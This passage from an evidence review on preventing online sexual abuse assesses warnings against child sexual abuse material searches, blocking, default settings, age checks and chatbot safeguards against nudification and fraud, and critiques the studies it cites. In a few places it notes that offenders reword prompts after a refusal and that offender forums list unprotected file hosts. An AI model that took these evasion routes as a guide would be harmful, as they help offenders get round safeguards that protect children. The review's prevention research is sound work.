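The final step, sharing the images, mostly happens on other services and sometimes offline. About two thirds of the 24 creators in Thorn's sample had shared their images, while 27 per cent said they had shown them to nobody. All ten offenders interviewed by Flynn and colleagues had shared theirs, usually in private messages, and one had printed them on T-shirts. American federal law now requires public platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, but this doesn't remove printed copies.

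A threat can also come before the image. Eight of the fifteen Australian victims had faced a threat to create a fake, and one said a friend had told her that he could edit a photo of her and nobody would know. *Reducing the Risk of Image Nudification* (2025) describes abusers who use nudified images to threaten and control current or former partners. Such a threat may work without an image if the victim knows that the tools exist. The offender then has no need to ask a chatbot for one, so a refusal cannot prevent the threat.

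### Romance scams and grooming

In the nudification script, the company behind a chatbot has some control over the account, the request, the repeated attempts and the saving of the image. It has much less control over a romance scam, where the offender pretends to love someone to get money. He sets up a false profile, finds a victim, wins their trust over weeks or months, asks for money and moves it out of reach.

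*Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts* (2023), a systematic review, found that scripts for different internet frauds shared three elements. Offenders communicated with victims, recruited helpers and used money mules, who pass stolen money through their own accounts. A chatbot mainly helps with the communication, and most of what it writes would look unremarkable, since an honest user might also ask for an affectionate message to someone far away. A dating site that can detect one profile courting thirty people, or a bank that can detect an unusual transfer, has much better evidence of fraud.

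Grooming, in which an adult builds up a child's trust in order to abuse the child, may not involve a chatbot. In Thorn's survey, 36 per cent of respondents said that someone they knew only online had asked them for sexual images while they were under 18. Not all of those requests will have come from adults or followed grooming, but they came through whatever service the two people were using to talk. An offender might use a chatbot to help write his messages, but the contact, the growing trust and the abuse all happen elsewhere. A chatbot may be more useful on the child's side, if the child describes what is happening and the chatbot suggests where to get help.

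### What makes abuse foreseeable

A company can only design against an abuse it can describe in advance. "A pupil will upload a classmate's photo and ask for a naked version" is specific enough because it identifies the user, the feature and the victim, so a tester can check what happens.

The best guide to how people will abuse a conversational AI is what they have already done with similar tools. Reddit users were putting celebrities' faces into pornography in 2017, and the undressing app DeepNude, which appeared in 2019, had more than 95,000 active users. In *What is the 'perverse customer journey'* (2024), Ajder recalls investigating a Telegram bot in 2020 that had digitally undressed women in hundreds of thousands of images, mostly women the users knew in real life. Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of women and girls on X in December 2025, eight years after the Reddit images.

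Fraud was just as predictable. Soon after ChatGPT came out, the European police agency Europol issued a report on the criminal use of language models, covering fraud and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or information), disinformation and cybercrime. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Kleinberg, Mozes and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on the subject, describes that report and an earlier catalogue of 21 risks, which separated the risks researchers had observed from those they only anticipated. That distinction is useful to a product team. Companies can easily foresee an old offence committed with a new tool, so they have little excuse for missing it.

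OpenAI and Anthropic add to this record by publishing reports on misuse of their products, including romance scams. A competitor that reads these reports cannot easily claim surprise when its own product is misused in the same way. The reports cover only the misuse that each company detected and decided to publish, so readers can learn from them that a kind of abuse occurs, but very little about how common it is.

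Testing before release can find problems before they cause an incident. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. A crime script would improve this testing because testers could follow the offence from a new account to a saved image, including the attempts after a refusal, instead of sending isolated prompts. Even a good test cannot show how many customers will ask for harmful output. The most serious case, sexual images of children, is also difficult to test because making them is a crime in many countries, whatever the reason.

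The abuse a company can foresee changes whenever it adds a feature. For example, once a text-only chatbot can also edit uploaded photographs, people can use it to nudify others, and nearly a decade of such incidents becomes relevant.

### Curious users and committed ones

Cornish and Clarke's distinction between predatory, mundane and provoked offenders suggests that the same refusal will affect users differently. In practice, the important division is between people who try something out of curiosity or on impulse and people who arrive with a plan and will keep trying.

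The motives described in the interviews ranged from curiosity to revenge. Some of the Australian offenders said they had wanted to see what the technology could do, and one was surprised and rather frightened by how easy it was. Among the creators in Thorn's research, one had acted on a dare and another "just to see what it would look like". An Australian man took revenge on a former partner by impersonating him on three dating apps with fake sexual images. Though very angry, he avoided using pictures that could be traced to him, much as situational prevention would predict.

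Cornish expected beginners to have poorly developed scripts and experienced offenders to have alternatives ready when something went wrong. If he was right, a refusal should end many beginners' attempts but only delay experienced offenders. A beginner's experiment can become a habit if friends approve, though, and a picture made on a dare can still reach the whole school. Seven of the ten Australian offenders had also misused real intimate images, so "curiosity" may partly be an answer that makes them look better.

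There seems to be no published estimate of how many chatbot misusers belong to each group. Thorn's 24 creators were 2 per cent of its sample. Flynn and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, in which about 8 per cent admitted to creating, distributing or threatening to distribute a digitally altered sexual image. The 8 per cent figure covers more kinds of behaviour and is not limited to AI. Neither survey measured how persistent people were. In the New Zealand court records, 11 of the 18 offenders had acted on only one day each. However, these were prosecuted cases, mostly involving real images, and someone who offends once may have planned it carefully.

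The share of attempts that safeguards stop depends heavily on the mix of casual and committed misusers. As an invented example, suppose a product has three safeguards in a row, and each stops half of the casual users who reach it but only a tenth of the committed ones. If 80 of 100 would-be misusers are casual, 10 casual users and about 15 committed ones get through all three, so the safeguards stop 75 per cent of attempts. If only 20 are casual, the same safeguards stop 39 per cent. In the first case, most of the people who get through are committed, so a fourth safeguard of the same kind would stop fewer people than the first.

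A company could roughly estimate from its own records what share of abusers are casual, by counting how many users stop after one refusal and how many keep trying. This would probably overstate the share, because some of those who stop will have gone to another product.

### Earlier attempts to apply the approach to AI

Several writers have already applied situational prevention, or something close to it, to AI. They have offered proposals rather than evaluations, so their work cannot show that misuse would fall.

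Birks and Clare (2023), in *Linking artificial intelligence facilitated academic misconduct to existing prevention frameworks*, made the most detailed attempt, which concerns students who cheat with ChatGPT. To increase the risk of being caught, they suggested comparing each student's supervised and unsupervised work, and asking some students to defend good essays in person. Borrowing from drug testing in sport, they also suggested that universities keep old essays and check them again as detection improved, so that students who escaped detection at first might still worry about being caught later. To remove excuses, students would sign a declaration of authenticity before submitting their work. Clearer rules and better preparation would reduce the pressure to cheat.

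Birks and Clare label their table of measures "hypothetical" and call for trials. But they describe situational crime prevention in general as effective "across all crime types", which is somewhat more confidence than the evidence on displacement supports. Nearly all of their measures change the university, and none changes ChatGPT. This is sensible for teachers, who do not control the product, but it gives ChatGPT's designers little they can use.

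Johnson (2024), in *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention*, argues that universities, police and governments have tended to react to new offences after they appear. He proposes thinking systematically about the future to identify opportunities for crime earlier, including crimes involving AI. This could help a company decide what to test before release, though the company would still need to find ways to prevent the offences it anticipates.

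Ajder's "perverse customer journey" is close to a crime script, though it comes from marketing rather than criminology. Companies normally map the steps by which someone becomes a loyal customer so they can remove obstacles. Ajder proposes mapping a misuser's steps and adding friction, meaning any extra step, delay or check that makes an action harder. In his example, a person who wants to fake a politician's voice must find a voice-cloning tool, obtain recordings, generate the audio and publish it. Search engines could rank the tools lower, payment companies could withdraw their services, and toolmakers could verify users and watermark the output.

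The idea appeals to product teams because they already know how to find the points where customers give up. Ajder accepts that well-resourced offenders will get round the obstacles, and aims to reduce misuse rather than eliminate it. He expects several points of friction to reinforce one another, which is plausible, but he offers no data on how many people any of them would stop.

A safeguarding framework presented at an information-systems conference in 2026 focuses on the conversation itself. It starts with the case of a murder suspect in Florida who allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. According to the proposal, the product flagged a question as dangerous but carried on when he reworded it. The framework would track how requests develop over a whole session, replace the choice between answering and refusing with a graded series of responses, and set rules for working with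 the police. It draws its theory from design research, not criminology. It has not been tested in a trial, and there is no estimate of how many novelists, worried relatives and true-crime enthusiasts it would flag.

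## Do warnings stop people who seek child abuse material online?

Instagram, TikTok, Google Search and Pornhub all show warnings when a search suggests that someone is looking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The warnings describe the law, the harm to children or where to find confidential help. Most companies have not published evaluations of their warnings. *Online Warning Messages for CSAM Prevention* (2025), a review by the Finnish child-protection organisation Protect Children, found uneven practice and gaps in the research.

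"Stopping" someone could mean that they leave the page, don't repeat the search, look for help, or commit fewer offences. Randomised trials have shown that warnings make some people leave a page, and that better wording increases clicks on a link to help. The evidence on repeat searches is weaker, though fairly encouraging. Nobody has shown that warnings reduce offending among people who seek CSAM, mainly because no study could follow them after they left.

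### Leaving the page

Researchers cannot legally or ethically offer people CSAM, so Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law in Tasmania, and his colleagues used "barely legal" pornography as the nearest lawful substitute. They built a honeypot, a decoy website where they could watch visitors who did not know about the study. The honeypot was a working bodybuilding site called GetFit, with articles on muscle and diet. Its advertisements included a fake one for a pornography site named Just Barely Legal. One of the researchers was Richard Wortley, whose criticism had led Cornish and Clarke to add provocations to their scheme.

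In the first trial, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues randomly divided 419 people who clicked on the advertisement into five groups (*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, 2021). The control group went straight to the fake site's entrance page, while the other four saw a full-screen warning first. The researchers then recorded who pressed "enter", which led only to an apology about routine maintenance.

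Of the 100 people in the control group, 73 per cent tried to enter. Of those warned that viewing the material "may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest", 48 per cent did, so the warning deterred roughly a third of the people who would otherwise have tried. A warning that the police might use IP addresses, which identify an internet connection, to track users worked about as well.

The two messages that did not clearly work were both about harm. One suggested that the material might lead users to become sexually aroused by children, and the other that the women shown might suffer lasting distress. More people in these groups turned back than in the control group, but Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) report in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* that the differences were not statistically reliable. The groups were also the smallest in the trial, with 74 and 65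 people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Everyone who saw a warning also had an extra page to click through, and the control group did not. Some of the drop may therefore have come from the extra step rather than the message. Testing a blank page with a "continue" button would have shown how much. The weaker results for the harm messages suggest that the words about police and the law mattered, but the researchers compared each message only with the control group, not with the other messages.

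In the second trial, described in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) advertised a different fake site on GetFit. The site, Swap My Babe, promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Without a warning, 60 per cent of those who clicked on the advertisement tried to enter. Among people who first read a warning that sharing sexual images of anyone who looks under 18 is a crime, 43 per cent did. When the same text came with a nine-second animation of a man being arrested for that crime, 38 per cent tried to enter.

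This is probably the closest of the trials to nudifying an acquaintance, because the site asked visitors for a picture of a real woman, who might well be someone they knew. But nobody could upload anything, so the trial measured only interest in such a site, and some of the men who pressed "enter" may not have intended to provide a picture.

A third paper, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), returned to "barely legal" pornography and added messages that encouraged people to seek help. About three quarters of the control group tried to enter the site, against 35 to 47 per cent of those who saw a warning. The therapeutic messages worked as well as the deterrent one, or nearly so, which suggests a company could offer help without making threats it can't carry out.

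However, the control group looks familiar. The paper's abstract gives odds ratios, which here divide the odds of entering without a warning by the odds of entering after one. For the most effective message the ratio was 5.02, and 35 per cent of the people who saw it tried to enter. If *p* is the share of the control group that tried to enter, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 5.02 \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 2.70, \qquad p \approx 0.73$$

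The figures for the least effective message, 47 per cent and a ratio of 3.05, give the same result. So the control group in 2024 had 100 people, of whom 73 tried to enter, as in 2021. The new deterrent message is also labelled D3, following D1 and D2 in the first trial. The two papers probably share a control group, although there is no mention of this in either abstract.

Sharing a control group would be fine if all the messages ran over the same months, but the third paper would not be an independent replication of the first. If the newer messages ran later, the comparison would not be properly random, because the site's visitors might have changed.

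CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's website for rating crime prevention programmes, classes the warnings as "Effective". That is a fair rating of whether they make people leave a page, but generous for whether they deter people from seeking CSAM. The rating rests on the first two trials, and for the 2021 trial its reviewers considered only the most successful message. The participants were probably young Australian men who had come to a fitness site, mostly through social media advertising, and clicked on an advertisement for something else. They seem more like Cornish and Clarke's mundane offenders, who need an excuse, than people who had set out to find images of abuse.

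### Searching again

Studies on real services reach people who have searched for CSAM, though the researchers have less control over what they compare. In February 2021, Pornhub began showing British users a warning whenever their search contained a term associated with CSAM. In March 2022 it added reThink, a chatbot with scripted answers that referred people to Stop It Now, a confidential service run by a British charity, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation.

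Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, put the total at 4.4 million warnings by the end of August 2023. They found that 0.101 per cent of all searches triggered the warning in July 2021, before the chatbot existed. The figure was 0.080 per cent in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, and 0.0875 per cent in July 2023, when it was off for most of the month.

Suspicious searches were declining over the whole period, so part of the fall between the first two Julys would probably have happened anyway. A straight line between the two Julys without the chatbot gives an expected rate of about 0.094 per cent for July 2022, and the actual rate was 15 per cent below that. This is modest evidence that the chatbot reduced these searches, but it depends on three single months, and Pornhub had changed the wording of its warning by the last of them.

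The figures are even weaker evidence about the effect of the warning itself, because Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before it appeared. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether the warning or something else led British users to search for CSAM less. Scanlan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the warning and chatbot "did reduce CSAM searches", which is more than the data can support.

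The project's best-known result is that about 82 per cent of the sessions with a warning had only one warning. Scanlan and colleagues call these the "desist" group. But some people would have made only one such search anyway, just as 27 per cent of the control group in the first honeypot trial turned back without a warning. The list of terms was also broad, and some people who used the vaguer ones may have had no interest in children. It included "young teen", which users typed on its own more than five times as often as "child porn".

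The 82 per cent figure is a share of sessions, and one person can have several. Pornhub tracked each session with a cookie stored in the browser, so one session could cover weeks of visits, while a private browsing window or a second device would start a new one. Someone who made one suspicious search on each of ten evenings, always in a private window, would look like ten people who had stopped. The later papers on Google and the dark web both wrongly restate the figure as 82 per cent of *users*.

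People who came to Pornhub looking for CSAM usually stayed after the warning and watched legal videos. That would be a good result if they watched those videos instead of illegal ones, but Pornhub's records do not show what they did on other sites. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have concluded that Pornhub did not have what they wanted and tried elsewhere.

Google's study is better because it has a comparison group. Google has placed a notice above the results of suspicious searches since 2013, and in the six months before February 2025 the notice appeared about 20 million times a month. The old version mainly told people where to report CSAM, while the new one put confidential help first and made the consequences of looking for such material more prominent.

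Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, sampled nearly 700,000 search sessions in nine countries that received the new notice and about 370,000 in five European countries that never had one. They measured how often a suspicious search was followed by another in the same session, then compared how this changed in the two groups. Repeat searching fell by 3.8 percentage points more where the notice had changed, or about one session in 26.

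This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if Google had changed nothing. Umbach and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, had only three weeks of earlier data to check this. The estimate rose to 5.6 points when they included only European countries. They also tried comparing people who searched in different languages within the same countries, but abandoned this because the trends already differed before the launch.

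The arrest of a former politician in a CSAM case in Denmark, one of the comparison countries, also complicated the results, because people there searched Google for news about it. Someone who made one such search looked the same in the data as someone who had searched for CSAM and given up. This probably hid part of the notice's effect by making repeat searching look rarer in the comparison group. It is also why a single search with no follow-up is poor evidence that someone has stopped seeking CSAM.

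The 3.8 points measure the advantage of a new notice over an old one, not the effect of having a notice at all. Google changed the wording, links and layout together, so the study doesn't show which of them mattered. It also covers only one session at a time. Someone who gave up would look the same in the logs as someone who closed Google and opened a browser for the dark web, as Umbach and colleagues point out.

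New warnings on Ahmia, a dark web search engine, had no detectable effect on searching. Ahmia covers sites on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. It blocks any search that contains one of 1,281 banned terms and shows a page about getting help. When Ó Ciardha and colleagues introduced a new set of warnings there in September 2025, the proportion of searches that triggered a warning did not clearly change, and it did not depend on which message people saw. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall or a small rise.

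They suggest that earlier measures may already have deterred most people who could be deterred. Searches for CSAM on Ahmia fell by 57.7 per cent between 2017 and 2024, while total searches doubled. But Ahmia returns no results for banned terms, so some of those people may just have switched to another search engine.

### Looking for help

Ahmia's new warnings did not reduce searching, but they brought many more clicks on the link to help. Ó Ciardha and colleagues wrote eight messages, one positive and one negative on each of four themes: the law, harm to children, the reader's ability to change, and the distress that searching causes. A ninth, neutral message only described ReDirection, an anonymous self-help programme. Ahmia showed one message a day in rotation for 70 days, except on every tenth day, when it chose a message at random for each warning.

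The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73 per cent before the campaign to 15.67 per cent during it. The random days provide the best evidence about wording, because all nine messages ran at the same time and in the same layout. The other eight messages all drew clicks at a higher rate than the neutral one. The most effective was the negative version of the harm message, which said that searching for and viewing such images adds to the harm to children. A rough calculation from its odds ratio suggests that people clicked about one time in five.

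Wording explains only part of the increase. Ahmia had also replaced a cluttered page of links with a simpler one, and on the random days users clicked even the neutral message 12.17 per cent of the time. This suggests that about half of the rise came from the new layout and half from the messages. A designer with time for only one change might reasonably start by removing the other links.

Other services report far lower rates. The chatbot on Pornhub led to 490 visits to the Stop It Now website in about a year and a half. In Google's nine countries, 0.73 per cent of sessions included a click on a help button. In the United Kingdom, where the old notice already had such a button, the rate rose from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent. *Preventive Pathways* (2026), Protect Children's report on the Ahmia campaign, also includes a survey of more than 6,000 people who had searched for CSAM. Of those who had seen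 a warning, 17 per cent said they had clicked for help or information.

| Where | What the figure counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub, UK | Visits to Stop It Now from the chatbot | Times the chatbot appeared | About 0.02% |
| Google, nine countries | Sessions with a click on a help button | Sampled sessions with a suspicious search | 0.73% |
| Google, UK, new notice | Sessions with a click on a help resource | Sessions with a suspicious search | 1.7% |
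| Ahmia, new warnings | Clicks on a help link | Warnings shown | 15.67% |
| Protect Children survey | People who said they had clicked | People who had seen a warning | 17% |

Click rates depend on whether researchers count warnings, sessions or people, so this table doesn't show that people on the dark web are twenty times as willing to seek help as people on Google. If a man triggers ten warnings in one session and clicks on one, the rate is 10 per cent if researchers count warnings, but 100 per cent if they count sessions or people.

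The pages also differed. On Google, the notice sat above a full page of other results. On Pornhub, users had to get through an exchange with the chatbot before following its link. Ahmia showed no results, so the links to the programme and to a research questionnaire were almost the only things to click on. Tor users may also have been less afraid that clicking would identify them. So the only fair comparisons are between messages, or between periods, on the same service.

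A click is also only the first step toward getting help. Scanlan and colleagues could link only 46 callers and online chat users to the Pornhub project, and some of them were not seeking to change their behaviour. Several were terrified that the police were coming. Others wanted technical support to remove the warning so that they could carry on, and grew angry when the staff couldn't provide it. The chatbot was busiest at ten in the evening, when the helpline was closed.

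There seems to be demand for help. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* reports a survey of people looking for CSAM through Tor search engines, in which 48 per cent said they were willing to stop. Only 14 per cent had looked for help and 4 per cent had received any, while 21 per cent said they were afraid to seek it. The respondents were anonymous and chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for others. Still, a well-placed link could narrow the large gap between wanting help and finding it.

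### Committing fewer offences

Warnings that send people to therapy should make some children safer if the therapy works. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2022 trial of online therapy for dark-web users, by Johanna Lätth and colleagues, as evidence that such programmes can reduce risk. But no study has followed the same people from a warning, through a programme, to their later behaviour, and those who click on a link may be the ones who were closest to stopping anyway.

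The only randomised trial to track people's conduct for months after a warning concerned grooming, not searches for CSAM. In *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025) studied Pigg Party, a Japanese app where users chat through cartoon avatars. About two thirds of its players are teenagers. A machine-learning model flagged players who seemed likely to break the app's rules on grooming or to be groomed, and the company sent a message to the flagged players in a randomly chosen half of the player base.

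The message said that the recipient's "way of playing" might lead to trouble. It reminded people not to share or ask for contact details, send pictures of themselves or arrange to meet. Among women, violations of the grooming rules were 22 per cent lower than in the control group for the first two weeks and between 11 and 16 per cent lower for the next ten weeks. Among men, there was no reliable difference at any point.

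The fall in violations may largely mean that potential victims became more careful, while men, who are more often the predators, carried on as before. If so, it does not supply the evidence that the other studies lack. The app's moderators recorded a violation whenever someone broke the rules, even if that was a girl whom an adult had talked into sending a photograph. The company sent everyone the same message because it could not tell predators from victims. Women who received it also used the app slightly less at night, when most violations happen.

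Takano and colleagues accept that a vague hint of monitoring may not be enough to deter likely offenders. Their message did not accuse anyone or mention the police, so the trial provides little evidence about how a blunter message would work. It does show that a warning can affect behaviour for weeks after people read it, an effect that none of the CSAM studies could measure.

Interviews with offenders seem less encouraging. Bailey, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, interviewed 20 British men arrested for accessing sexual images of children, 12 of whom had been convicted. Fourteen said they had never come across an online warning. Those who had seen one closed it, went back a page or ignored it. One said he "carried on" after seeing messages that he might be accessing illegal images.

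These men are a poor sample for judging whether warnings work, because anyone who had seen a warning early on and stopped would probably never have been arrested, and so could not have taken part. The interviews show that some people can easily dismiss a warning. This fits the honeypot trials, where between a third and a half of the men pressed "enter" after most of the warnings.

The men's accounts also support some of the assumptions behind situational prevention. Several had considered the risk of being caught when choosing how to look for images, and six said that ease of access had determined their method. Seven thought a warning about what they were accessing would have stopped them, particularly if it had said that the search could be traced. However, such claims are easy to make after an arrest, and some of the men also described pushing aside all thought of the consequences while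 they were aroused, which is when an online warning appears.

Protect Children's survey had more encouraging results. Three in four people who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. But the figure combines the two, so someone who felt ashamed for a minute and then continued would count the same as someone who never searched again.

### Which words work best

Messages about harm were the least effective in the 2021 honeypot trial but the most effective in the Ahmia experiment. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2021 trial measured whether people stayed away from a site, while the Ahmia experiment measured whether they clicked on a link. The messages also described different harms. The women on Just Barely Legal were supposedly adults who had chosen to appear, so a warning about their distress was easier to dismiss than one about abused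 children.

A warning that the police can trace an IP address is alarming to someone on an ordinary website, but much less so to someone who chose Tor to hide his address. Ahmia's legal messages mentioned arrest but not tracing, and they drew fewer clicks than the harm messages. But the differences between the eight messages were modest, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues do not recommend any one of them for every service.

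People do not reliably predict which wording will work best. In an earlier study, Ó Ciardha and colleagues asked people to rank possible search-engine warnings. They expected messages about the law and harm to be best at stopping a search, and those about relief from distress to be best at persuading someone to get help. On Ahmia, the distress messages drew the fewest clicks of the eight. A company that used a focus group to choose its warning could therefore choose badly, but any service with enough traffic can test the alternatives instead.

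### When people stop noticing

A warning that works at first may stop working after a person has seen it many times. Psychologists call this weakening response habituation. According to *When information security depends on font size*, a study of computer-security warnings, habituation helps explain why people obey such warnings less over time. The effect can also carry over to a new warning if it looks like familiar ones.

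During the Pornhub project, requests to the chatbot for information about Stop It Now fell faster than the number of times the chatbot appeared. Scanlan and colleagues say the chatbot's impact declined most noticeably after the first three months. They suspect that the same people were seeing the same message again in sessions recorded as new.

Repetition also seemed to weaken the message on Pigg Party. Women who received it twice committed fewer violations for about four weeks, but those who received it three times showed no reliable improvement. They may have grown used to the message. Alternatively, the model may have kept selecting the same players because they had not responded, so the group with three messages was made up of those hardest to influence. A similar selection effect could have occurred on Pornhub if the users who wanted help asked for it early and stopped triggering the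 chatbot.

The usual advice, which Protect Children also gives, is to keep changing the message. In interviews and focus groups for *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology*, some potential users of Salus, an app that blocks CSAM on a person's own device, also asked to be able to change the notice themselves so that they would not become "numb" to it.

On Ahmia, where the message changed every day, the click rate did not clearly decline over the 70 days. This is consistent with the advice but does not confirm it, because Ahmia had no comparison group that saw the same new message throughout. The rate had also been steady in the ten weeks before the campaign, when the page never changed. A service could test the advice by showing a random half of its users the same notice each time and the other half a changing one, if it could recognise returning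 users.

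## Do blocking, default settings and age checks protect children online?

A user can ignore a warning and carry on. A company can instead remove the opportunity by refusing to load a page, rejecting an upload or stopping an adult from messaging a child. Like a steering lock, these measures block an act rather than discourage it, so they ought to be a better test of situational prevention than warnings.

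The evidence on blocking, default settings and age checks is weaker. There seems to be no randomised trial of any of them, and no good estimate of how many offences they have prevented. Companies and regulators mostly publish counts of blocked requests, removed images or completed age checks. These counts can rise because the system has improved or because more people are encountering it, and they don't show what people did next. Evidence on where people go is more useful. Some children and offenders turn away from services with effective barriers, but many of them move to services without any.

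### Blocking pages and matching images

Page blocking uses a list of web addresses known to contain CSAM, kept up to date by organisations such as Interpol and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. When someone requests a listed page, the internet provider's address lookup service blocks the connection.

*Access denied* (2025), a study by the Edinburgh child-safety institute Childlight, counted more than 853,000 blocked requests worldwide over two days in September 2024, or about five every second. This figure does not measure how many people made the requests or how many offences were prevented. Childlight acknowledges that some requests may have come from web crawlers, programs that visit many pages automatically, and that one person may have made several. The data also leave out pages that are not on the block lists, so if someone gave up on a blocked page and found an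 unlisted one, the second visit would not be counted.

The study is better evidence of how few people hid where their requests came from. Only 15 per cent of the requests came through a proxy and 2.5 per cent through a virtual private network (VPN), both of which route traffic through another computer to disguise its origin. Less than 1 per cent came through Tor. People who hide carefully may be less likely to appear in such data, but many people evidently take no precautions, and a simple block at least interrupts them.

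Image matching checks uploads instead of addresses. Software turns each known abuse image into a short code, called a hash, and the service compares every new upload with a database of these hashes. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, describes the two main kinds in *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025): cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files, and perceptual hashes, which also match similar images and so should catch more.

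Both kinds recognise only images that somebody has already identified. New photographs and newly generated AI images are not in the database. Matching also fails on end-to-end encrypted messages, because the company carrying them cannot read them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *High public concern at spread of child sexual abuse images and videos* calls for services to avoid this problem by checking images before they are uploaded.

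The best evidence that matching affects offenders comes from their own advice to each other. *Uncovering and Overcoming Offender Tactics for Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Barker, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts from 15 dark web forums. The forums strongly discouraged members from using mainstream storage services such as Dropbox and Google Drive, because some of these detect abuse images and report them to the authorities. So matching seems to keep this group away from the services that use it. But the forums also kept lists of smaller hosts to use instead, including one list of 60, which is a clear case of displacement.

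### Limits on messages from strangers

Instagram's owner, Meta, introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024. These accounts are private by default, so teenagers have to approve new followers and only followers can see their posts. The strictest message settings also apply automatically. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to relax these protections. Defaults are useful because they protect people who never open the settings menu, which is presumably most people.

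Interviews with groomers suggest that first contact is a sensible step to obstruct. For *Understanding and Deterring Online Child Grooming*, Wefers, Dieseth and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 men, of whom five had been convicted, one charged and eight placed under investigation. A common method was to send a short greeting to many users and carry on with whoever replied, often both adults and children. That only works if messaging strangers takes almost no effort. If a service delivered messages only between people who had already accepted each other, these men would first have to persuade each child to accept them.

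The men had not tried hard to hide their identities, although one used a pay-as-you-go phone. Some switched to another service when a chat platform did not let them exchange pictures, so leaving out that feature moved part of the offence elsewhere but did not stop it. When Wefers and colleagues asked what would have helped, the men suggested linking accounts to identifying information and having someone, perhaps the police, visibly supervise the site.

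These men are not a representative sample of groomers. Police decoys had caught most of them, so groomers who are good at spotting decoys are probably missing from the sample. The interviewers worked for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that was helping the men, and the men knew they were not anonymous to it, so they had a reason to present themselves as lonely people whom a small obstacle would have stopped. Thirteen of the 14 said they had never intended to meet a child, which may be true, but one would expect them to say so even if it were not.

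Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) tested 47 of Instagram's safety features using test accounts for a teenager, a parent and a malicious adult. It rated 30 as ineffective or no longer available, nine as helpful but limited, and eight as fully working. The Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk* reports that adults could easily message teenagers who did not follow them, which Teen Accounts were supposed to prevent.

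The BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims* says that the campaign groups behind the report want stricter laws, and that Meta says the report misstates how the tools work. The headline figure of 30 out of 47 also covers other tools, such as those for managing time on the app, so it is not the failure rate of the contact limits. Still, testing whether a stranger's message arrives leaves less room for judgement than the overall ratings do.

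A wider audit in 2026 produced similar results. The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* reports that 51 of the 86 safety features tested on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube failed. On Snapchat, adult accounts could find and message teenage accounts without restriction. Northeastern Global News reports that 34 of the 51 were "broken", meaning they defeated their own purpose or were trivially easy to get round. The auditors also failed features that worked but were buried in menus. That is fair for tools users have to turn on themselves, but being hard to find would matter much less for a setting that is on by default. The companies largely disputed the findings, according to Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*.

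Fairplay compares this kind of testing to crash-testing a car. A crash test shows what happens in a collision, but not how often collisions happen. Similarly, the test accounts show that an adult can reach a teenager, but not how many adults do, or how many more would without the default settings.

A survey of children described by TIME gives more direct evidence about real contacts. Of the children who had received unwanted messages on Instagram, nearly 60 per cent said the messages came from users they believed to be adults, and nearly 40 per cent said they came from someone who wanted a sexual or romantic relationship. Meta disputes this research too. Even if the answers are accurate, showing whether such messages have become rarer would require a comparable survey from before the change.

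Companies could test fairly easily whether these measures protect children. *Ofcom warns TikTok and YouTube remain unsafe for children* (Shah, 2026) reports that Snapchat agreed in May 2026 to block adult strangers from contacting children by default. A company making such a change could introduce it to a random half of teenage accounts a few weeks early and compare the number of unwanted approaches in each half. Fairplay points out that Meta tends to publicise how many safety tools it has released rather than what they achieve.

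Companies may also be relying less on protective defaults. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) describes Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat moving away from them and towards tools such as parental controls, which protect only the children whose parents use them.

Contact limits have two further gaps. They depend on knowing who is a child, and some of the men Wefers and colleagues interviewed had told children that they were teenagers. Rules that block messages from adult strangers also don't protect children from other children, such as classmates. According to *Designing for Safety* (2026), a toolkit from the Australian regulator eSafety, police in England and Wales report that children commit about half of the child sexual abuse and exploitation offences they investigate.

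### Age checks

Age assurance means estimating or checking a user's age. The most common method in Britain is facial age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from a picture of their face. The next most common compares the person's face with a photo on an identity document. A careful service also checks that a live person is in front of the camera and sets its pass mark above 18 to allow for error. Some social media companies instead infer age from how someone behaves on the platform, but Ofcom seriously doubts that this is effective.

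Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counts more than 69 million age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, after new British duties took effect in July. That was 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The total doesn't show how many children were protected, and most of the people checked may have been adults. On average, 57.8 per cent of those who completed a check passed. Some of the rest may also have been adults, because an adult who looks younger than the age needed to pass will fail.

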